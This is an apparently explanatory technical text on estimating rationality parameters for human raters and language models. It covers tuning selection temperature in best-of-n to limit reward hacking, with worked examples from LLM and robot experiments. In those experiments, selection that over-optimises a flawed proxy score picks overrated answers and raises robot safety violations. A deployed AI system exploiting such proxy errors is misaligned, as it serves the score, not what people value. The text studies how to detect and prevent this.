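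Data from a betting game show the same pattern. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had 74 students decide whether to accept a bet, which took place only if both players accepted. Players who declined could expect 36 points. In some rounds, player 2 knew that the bet would pay only 3 points, and in others that it would pay 51. In both cases, the right choice was the same whatever player 2 believed about the opponent. Students accepted the bad bet 5.5% of the time and the good one 96.7% of the time. The β that best fitted the whole game was 0.23 per point, which predicts acceptance rates of 12.9% and 78.7%. This β was reasonably accurate for player 1, who never knew exactly what the bet would pay, but predicted far too many mistakes in player 2's easy decisions.

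### Whether β carries over

The same 74 students also played 17 other games once each, although one session's data was lost for three of these games because of technical problems. Rogers and colleagues estimated β separately for each game. Thirteen estimates were between 0.03 and 0.18 per point, two were 0.42 and 0.98, and two were infinite.

Some of this variation is chance, since each game had at most 74 people, but not all of it. Fitting one β to all 17 games gives an estimate of 0.10 and lowers the log-likelihood by 57.9 compared with fitting a separate β to each game. If β were constant, twice this drop would exceed 26 only 5% of the time, and here it is 116.

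That estimate is still useful for rough predictions. Compared with random guessing, the common β achieves about half of the improvement that an exact match to the observed frequencies would, and separate values achieve about 71%. A designer could use a borrowed β to predict that people will usually prefer an option worth 30 points more. But if β is wrong by a factor of five or more, any utility gap inferred from it is wrong by the same factor.

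McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for other games also vary by about this much. According to Turocy, with money measured in cents at 1982 prices, they found a β of about 1.3 in a card game with four actions per player and about 0.25 in a similar game with five. Both figures use the same unit, so differences in currency cannot explain the gap.

Changing the size of the payoffs is a more direct test. If β stays constant when payoffs are measured in cents, multiplying every payoff by 10 should make choices much less noisy. Friedman and Ward note that experiments have often contradicted such predictions. If people respond to payoffs relative to the largest prize, for example, their choices stay the same and the estimated β falls by a factor of 10. A β measured with small payments would then greatly overstate how carefully people choose when much more is at stake.

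Differences between people can make β look unstable even if each person's β is constant. For example, half the members of a group might have β = 0.2 and the other half β = 2.

| Gap between the options | β = 0.2 | β = 2 | Whole group | β inferred from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 88% | 72% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 69% | 100% | 84% | 0.42 |

An analyst who estimated β from the smaller gap would predict that the group picks the better option 98% of the time at the larger gap. The true figure is 84%, because the careless members still make many mistakes and the careful members already made almost none at the smaller gap.

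Rogers and colleagues looked for such differences by letting β vary across players. This did not significantly improve the fit in any single game. It did across all 17 games together, but the log-likelihood improved by less than 1%. This is weak evidence that people are alike, because the researchers used only the total number of choices for each action and did not follow individual students from game to game. A model in which players also underestimate how carefully others choose fitted the pooled data better, which again suggests that some of the apparent noise comes from beliefs.

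### People who give feedback to AI systems

Developers face the same problem when they combine several types of feedback. A person may find it easy to say which of two robot movements is better but hard to demonstrate a good movement with a joystick. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) recommends estimating β separately for each type instead of using one default value. In simulations and a user study, this made the learned rewards more accurate. It helped even when people made systematic mistakes that the logit model does not describe.

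The weights matter when different types of feedback disagree. Suppose a system starts with equal probabilities that A is 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than B. Each choice of A then adds β to the log-odds that A is better, and each choice of B subtracts β. A person demonstrates B three times, with β = 0.5, and then picks A in one careful comparison, with β = 2. The total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the system should assign a 62% probability to A being better. If it uses β = 1 for every choice, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and it assigns an 88% probability to B being better.

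Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β can be especially harmful. A rater with β = 0.5 picks the worse of these two options 38% of the time. If the system assumes β = 5, a single choice makes it 99% certain that the chosen option is better, so 38% of the time it will be almost certain of the wrong answer. If it assumes β = 0.1, a single choice makes it only 52% certain. This is too cautious, but the system can compensate by asking more questions.

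They also found that demonstrations are usually more informative than comparisons, but that comparisons become more informative when people's choices are very noisy, even if β is the same for both.

Some comparisons are also more likely than others to trigger a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting β for each comparison according to the expected bias. With a low β, the system learns little from a suspect choice but does not discard it.

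In this example, A's true utility is 1 unit higher than B's. In 100 fair comparisons with β = 1, raters choose A 73 times. In another 100, B is longer but no more useful, and raters choose A only 40 times. The table gives the utility gap that maximum likelihood infers.

| Data | β = 1 for every comparison | β = 0.2 for the biased comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and biased comparisons | 0.26 | 0.85 |
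| Biased comparisons only | −0.41 | −2.03 |

With both sets of data, lowering β for the biased comparisons brings the estimate much closer to the true gap of 1. With only the biased comparisons, lowering β roughly doubles the error, from 1.41 to 3.03, because a 60–40 preference for B among raters assumed to be very erratic implies that B is much better. Lowering β therefore helps only if other comparisons, or a prior that favours small gaps, also influence the estimate. A low β describes a rater who makes errors in both directions, whereas a biased rater makes them mostly in one. If the developer knows the direction, adding a term for length to the model of the rater's choices corrects the error more directly.

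### Language models as choosers

The same procedure can estimate β for a language model that chooses between options described in a prompt. This is in some ways easier than with people, because the analyst can ask the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, so no answer influences the next. If the answer is a single token, the analyst may also be able to read its probability directly.

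However, the estimated β depends on the sampling temperature, which the user controls. A language model computes a score for each possible token, divides the scores by this temperature, and applies softmax. For one-token answers, halving the temperature therefore doubles the log-odds between any two options, and so doubles the estimated β.

| Sampling temperature | Chooses the option that is better by 2 points | Estimated β per point |
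|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.10 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

The model's scores are the same in every row, so a published β for a language model is hard to interpret without the sampling temperature. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the relation between β and temperature is no longer exact, because the temperature also affects which reasoning the model produces.

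At temperature 0, a model can give the same answer every time and still choose badly. For example, if it always picks the first option listed, swapping the options reverses its choice. Order effects can also distort the estimate of β at higher temperatures. Suppose a model picks the better option 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 75% and a β of 0.55 per point, as in the example at the start. Averaging the log-odds for the two orders instead gives 1.30, or a β of 0.65 per point, and half the difference between them gives a bias of 0.90 towards whichever option comes first. An analyst can separate the effect of position from preference only by recording the order, for people as well as for language models.

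Estimates of β also depend on the scale of the payoffs stated in a prompt. If a prompt offers a language model a prize of 200 points instead of 2 and the model still picks it over nothing 75% of the time, the estimated β falls from 0.55 per point to 0.0055, which makes the model look 100 times as noisy. Comparisons between models should therefore use identical payoffs or report the choice probabilities alongside β. Varying the scale is also a good test of the logit model, since a language model with a constant β of 0.55 per point would choose the 200-point prize practically every time.

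The largest difficulty is that the analyst has to know what the model values. In many games, researchers assume that each player cares only about its own points. Suppose a model can give up 1 point so that another player gains 3, and it does so 90% of the time. The log-odds of giving are 2.20, but the estimated β depends on how much the model values the other player's points.

| Value of the other player's points, relative to its own | Utility gained by giving | Estimated β |
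|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.10 |

An analyst who assumes pure self-interest and rules out negative values of β will report a β of zero and conclude that the model chooses at random, although its behaviour is highly predictable. The other two rows fit the observed choice equally well, but their β values differ by a factor of four. Varying the amounts would help distinguish them. For example, if the model stops giving when the other player gains only 1.5 points, a weight of 1 becomes hard to defend. Until the analyst has tested the assumed payoffs in this way, a low β may only mean that those payoffs are wrong.

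### Why β does not determine λ

A precise estimate of β does not determine how sharply an AI system should follow the score U that it learns from raters' choices. β describes inconsistency in those choices, which more data can average out. Argmax is dangerous because of the errors in U that remain after averaging.

Suppose two groups of raters both have β = 0.55. The first group chooses inconsistently but values V, so with enough comparisons U ranks every option correctly and the best λ is infinite. The second group is equally inconsistent but also values confident answers, including false ones. More comparisons make the estimate of this shared mistake more precise but don't remove it, and the best λ may be low or even zero. Because β is the same for both groups, no formula that uses β alone can give the right λ for each, and the designer also needs independent evidence of V.

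## Setting the temperature and checking the result

Because β does not determine λ, a designer has to find λ by experiment. The experiment needs a sample of cases in which someone has measured V, or at least has a better estimate of it than U.

### The calibration procedure

1. Collect prompts or situations typical of the system's real use, and draw n candidates for each from the baseline.
2. Score every candidate with U.
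3. Measure V for the same candidates. For a maths problem, this can mean checking the known answer. Otherwise it might mean asking an expert, or a stronger model that costs too much to run every time.
4. Put U on a common scale, so that a given λ means the same thing in every case.
5. Calculate expected V at many values of λ, including zero and infinity, and keep the best one.
6. Test that λ on cases that played no part in choosing it.
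7. Repeat the process when the baseline model, the scorer, the number of candidates or the type of task changes.

Step 3 requires deciding what to measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that selection rules with good guarantees for expected V can be suboptimal for the win rate, which is how often one answer beats another. Suppose one rule always gives answers worth 0.6, and another gives answers worth 0.7 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second rule wins 80% of comparisons with the first, but its expected V is lower, at 0.56. A designer who calibrates on win rate would choose the second rule, even though 20% of its answers are worthless.

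For step 4, one can divide U by its typical spread among candidates for the same case, or replace each score with its percentile (from 0 to 1) among the baseline's answers to the same prompt. With many candidates, softmax on percentiles picks an answer at about the 81st percentile on average when λ = 5, the 95th when λ = 20 and the 99th when λ = 100. Like a quantiliser, the percentile method uses only the ranking of the scores.

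Step 6 guards against the optimiser's curse. If a designer tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one with the highest measured V, that V will tend to be too high. Comparing the settings on the same candidates reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose two settings give different answers to 10% of 200 questions, and every answer is either right or wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy can then be as large as 2.2 percentage points, so a measured gain of 2 points may be due to chance.

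### How HedgeTune finds λ

HedgeTune, the algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, searches for the λ at which the covariance of U and V is zero. For soft best-of-n, it works as follows.

1. Convert the scores to percentiles.
2. Draw many menus of n candidates.
3. For a trial value of λ, calculate the softmax probability of each candidate within its menu.
4. Using those probabilities, calculate the covariance of U and V within each menu, then average over the menus.
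5. Raise λ if the average is positive, lower it if the average is negative, and continue until the average is close to zero.

A real run would use thousands of menus, but two are enough to show the calculation. V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Percentiles of the three candidates | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.70, 0.95 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | 0, 1, 0 |

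| λ | Expected V, question 1 | Expected V, question 2 | Average | Average covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.038 |
| 5.2 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | −0.005 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

HedgeTune would set λ to 5.2, which does better than either argmax or a completely random choice. This value is a compromise, because the best λ would be infinite for question 1 alone and about 2.8 for question 2 alone.

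The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee of a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-n, and that simple estimators became numerically unstable for that method. The covariance can also be zero at a low point, or at a peak that is lower than another. Once V is known for every candidate, calculating expected V over the whole range of λ takes almost no compute and avoids these mistakes.

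The same work describes best-of-Poisson, a way to soften a choice with less computation. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many candidates and takes the one with the highest score. When scores are percentiles, this rule's KL divergence from the baseline is at most about 0.007 higher than that of softmax with the same average score. An average of 20 candidates gives the same average percentile as softmax with λ = 20.

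### Calibrating with fewer measurements

HedgeTune needs V for every candidate it samples. A company that has only logged user feedback has one measurement per prompt, for the answer the user saw. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose n from such data.

Their method uses the percentile u of each logged answer. If there are no ties, best-of-n gives an answer at that percentile about n × u^(n−1) times as often as the baseline does. With n = 8, this ratio is 5.6 for an answer at the 95th percentile and 0.06 for one at the median. Weighting the logged values of V by these ratios estimates what best-of-8 would have achieved. Schweisthal and colleagues combine this estimate with predictions of V to reduce the variance. The combined estimate stays valid for large samples even when the predictions are poor.

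The estimates become much less precise as n grows, because few logged answers lie near the top. In one simulation, the 95% confidence interval for expected V was 0.05 wide at n = 8 and 0.46 wide at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore recommend a cautious rule. For each n, the designer calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement over the baseline, adjusted for the number of n values tried. The designer then picks the n with the highest limit, or keeps the baseline if no limit is above zero. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, this rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimate.

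A designer could choose λ in the same way, because softmax also gives each answer a known weight, exp(λU)/Z. The confidence limits would again widen as the choice became sharper.

### Soft choice in language models

HedgeTune's developers first tested it with deliberate errors. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small language model and used a reward model's scores as V. To make U, they copied these scores but reversed the relationship between U and V for the top 5, 10, 15 or 20% of summaries. They measured success by how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

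Even with only the top 5% corrupted, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates. Both methods used the same number of candidates, but a designer could also protect against the errors by drawing fewer. The experiment used a single prompt, so it could not show whether the best λ for one task suits another.

A second experiment used errors that arose in training. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and an established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied V. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, both with clean labels and with 25% label noise. They used these models to score the answers to 800 of the prompts.

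Reward hacking was stronger with noisy labels and with smaller training sets. Where hacking occurred, the true reward under best-of-n rose to a peak and then fell as n grew. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. In some other runs, any use of the proxy made the answers worse, so the best λ was zero.

Soft choice therefore protected the system when it drew too many candidates, but it did not beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n, which also takes less computation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found in theory and experiments that soft choice helps most when the proxy is poor.

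### Soft choice in robots

The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tested soft choice on outcomes that matter more directly. The robot had to complete 60 simulated tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, while following safety rules, such as avoiding nearby hands. At each decision, a model proposed 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator forecast each sequence's result over five control steps and scored it, half for safety and half for progress. The researchers added errors to these forecasts but not to the simulated world in which the robot acted.

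They tried argmax and four values of λ, with ten attempts at each task. To make λ comparable, they divided the scores by their typical spread among candidates for the same decision. This spread was nearly five times as large under position noise as under the other errors. The table shows the setting that produced the highlighted improvement for each error.

| Error in the forecasts | Safe completion, argmax | Safe completion, soft | Violations, argmax | Violations, soft |
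|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (λ = 16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (λ = 8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise of 10 cm in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (λ = 2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. Very soft selection (λ = 0.5) lost most of the gain under the two movement errors. No single λ was best for both measures under every error, so a λ calibrated under one kind of error could easily be wrong for another.

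These gains are uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, a difference of 4.3 points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The reported settings were also chosen using the same attempts that produced the figures, so a fresh test would probably show smaller gains.

With error-free forecasts, argmax completed 49.8% of attempts safely and broke a rule in 4.5%. Soft choice with faulty forecasts had a higher completion rate than this in two of the three cases. The difference may be chance, but even a perfect forecast of the next five steps is only a proxy for finishing the whole task safely.

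### Correcting the score instead

A designer with enough measurements of V to tune λ could use them to improve U instead. HedgeTune's calculation, for example, relies on a curve that gives the average V at each percentile of U, and that curve is already a corrected score. If the percentiles compare answers to the same prompt, then by the averaging argument, choosing the candidate with the highest value on the curve is at least as good, on average, as any random choice based on the percentiles.

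A toy example from the HedgeTune work illustrates the difference. V is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th.

| Rule | Expected V |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.19 |
| Best of 80 candidates by U | 0.32 |
| Best-of-n with the best n (12 or 13) | 0.68 |
| Softmax over the whole baseline, λ = 13 | 0.67 |
| Best of 80 candidates by the corrected score | 0.99 |

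Softmax and a smaller n both avoid some of the overrated answers at the top, but the corrected score avoids nearly all of them. In practice, the designer would have to estimate the curve, and the estimate would be least reliable at the top, where there are few answers to measure.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) corrects the score by combining several sources, which can include reward models and the probabilities that different language models assign to an answer. The method multiplies each source's score by a weight, adds up the results and applies softmax. It starts with all the weights at 1 and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction raises expected V on a calibration set. The softmax has no separate λ, so the size of the weights sets how sharp the choice is, and their ratios determine how much each source counts.

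Weights can also be negative. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired a model with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could vary. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the rate for random guessing, the method gave it a negative weight and treated its preference for an answer as evidence against that answer. Wang and colleagues note that HedgeTune is essentially the special case with a single non-negative weight, which could only ignore such a scorer.

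They also work out a case in which hard choice is best. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and let Lᵢ be the log-odds that source i gives the right one. A negative Lᵢ means that the source favours the wrong answer. Across questions, the L values follow a joint normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. With weights w, the combined log-odds have mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. Argmax is right whenever the combined log-odds are positive, which has probability

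Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. This gives reliable sources more weight and reduces the weight of sources that repeat one another's errors.

In the next table, each source has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and every weight is 1. The last column uses Wang and colleagues' approximation for softmax.

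| Sources | Argmax is right | Softmax is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84% | 70% |
| Two with correlation 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Two uncorrelated | 92% | 83% |

Larger weights bring softmax closer to argmax, but softmax never does better than argmax, because for a lead of any given size, the right answer is ahead more often than the wrong one. Reward hacking breaks this condition by often giving wrong answers the largest leads. The result therefore supports argmax only after the correction has dealt with those errors.

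Wang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with four small language models. One model generated up to 200 candidate answers to each question, and all four scored them. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 1,119 others. The table gives accuracy averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the answers | No selection | Softmax, fitted weights | Argmax, fitted weights |
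|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Argmax on the corrected score beat softmax with all four models, even though the researchers had fitted the weights for softmax. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, the correction made little difference, and the best uncorrected method did about as well.

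### When the correction does not carry over

The robot experiments tested the same kind of correction with less success. For each type of forecast error, the researchers fitted one weight for safety and one for progress. For the two movement errors, they fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. For position noise, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 tasks, which makes the result look better than it would on new tasks. They used soft choice with both the original and the fitted weights.

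| Error in the forecasts | Safe completion, original → fitted | Violations, original → fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Noise in object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

The fitted weights did slightly better in the first case and worse on both measures in the second. With position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and safe completions and violations both rose.

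This comparison also changed how sharp the choice was. When the arm responded too weakly, the original rule multiplied both scores by about 326 before applying softmax. The fitted rule multiplied safety by about 109 and progress by about 86. Its choices were therefore much noisier, which may explain some of its losses. A cleaner test would choose λ separately for each set of weights.

### Penalising uncertain scores

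Another kind of correction lowers a score when there is less reason to trust it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure error as the average squared difference between U and V under the baseline. They prove that the loss these errors can cause in best-of-n grows with the square root of n, so 100 times as many candidates can mean 10 times the loss.

Their remedy is itself a random rule. Instead of KL divergence, it charges for a quantity called chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an option's probability more heavily. The resulting probabilities are

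P(i) = b(i) × max(0, U(i) − c) / κ,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Options below the cut-off are never chosen. Above it, probability grows in proportion to the score, whereas under softmax it grows exponentially.

In the earlier example with three answers, a cut-off of 0.48 gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 95.5%, 0% and 4.5%. Expected V is 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best softmax and 0.880 for the best quantiliser.

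Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable κ, their rule has the best possible guarantee for a given average squared error, up to a constant factor. The guarantee does not get worse as n grows, so a designer can choose n to fit the computing budget and tune only κ. The right κ depends on the size of the errors and on how often the baseline produces good answers, both of which are usually unknown.

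Huang and colleagues found that the new rule helped most when the reward model was weak. They tested the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K with 8,192 candidates. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the new rule did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned its parameter κ but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

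In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty directly from each answer's score U and then use argmax. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts badly for unfamiliar answers, so its error measures how unusual an answer is, and the penalty is a multiple of that error. The next table gives accuracy with 512 candidates and a network trained only on GSM8K.

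| Task | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths problems | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty improved results on all three tasks. But on the two tasks the network had not trained on, ignoring the reward model worked best. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers. On a task where the best answers are unusual, the penalty could remove them.

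### Whether to tune λ or improve U

The averaging argument and the GSM8K results both support correcting the score. A correction can separate good high-scoring answers from bad ones, whereas lowering λ makes both less likely. If a few hundred measurements show what the overrated answers have in common, the designer should use that information to correct U.

Tuning λ still has some advantages. Because λ is a single number, a small sample can be enough to rule out a very bad setting, while a flexible correction can overfit the same sample. The robot weights that came from only three tasks may be an example of such overfitting. A developer who uses another company's reward model may also be unable to retrain it, but can usually adjust its output.

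The designer can also combine the two methods by correcting U with one part of the measurements, choosing λ for the corrected score with a second, and testing the result on a third. The settings tried should include argmax. If argmax does best on the test cases, noise does not help with the remaining errors. If a finite λ does best, the correction has missed something, and the cases where argmax and softmax differ are a good place to look for it.

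Another option is to use the better judge while the system is running. If checking all 75 candidates is impractical, the system can select the five with the highest U scores and the judge can choose among them. This applies the measurements of V where U is most likely to be misleading, but it cannot recover a good answer that ranked sixth on U.

### Signs of a bad setting

The clearest sign is that U rises while V falls. In one task, a robot had to put down a frying pan, choosing its movements using noisy position forecasts. Increasing the number of candidate movements from 5 to 75 raised the average score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196. When the same movements were scored with error-free forecasts, their average score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task using noisy forecasts, but always did when it chose movements using error-free ones.

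However, a designer should not wait for U to rise. In two groups of tasks where the forecasts exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion and the average score both fell as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75. A worse choice can lead the robot into situations where every available movement scores badly. Only regular measurements of V would show what had gone wrong.

Another sign is that the gain disappears or becomes a loss on new tasks, which probably means the setting depends on features of the calibration cases. Some shrinkage is normal, because the designer chose the setting that looked best on those cases. Results for each type of task are more informative than a single average, because a λ that is too high for one type and too low for another can still look acceptable overall.

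Average V can also improve while rare, severe harms stay the same or become more common. In a banana-placing task, the robot finished every attempt with both 5 and 50 candidates, but the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. A designer who measured only completion would have missed this increase.

Filtering out options that look unsafe does not solve this. For the noisy position forecasts, the researchers tried a rule that considered only movements with no predicted violation. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger search found more unsafe movements that looked safe in the forecasts, and no rule that relies only on those forecasts can distinguish them from movements that are safe.

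A small calibration set provides little evidence about rare harms. If none occurs in 200 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. The designer should therefore set a separate limit on severe harm, test the cases where it is most likely, and reject any λ that leads to harm above the limit, however high its average V.
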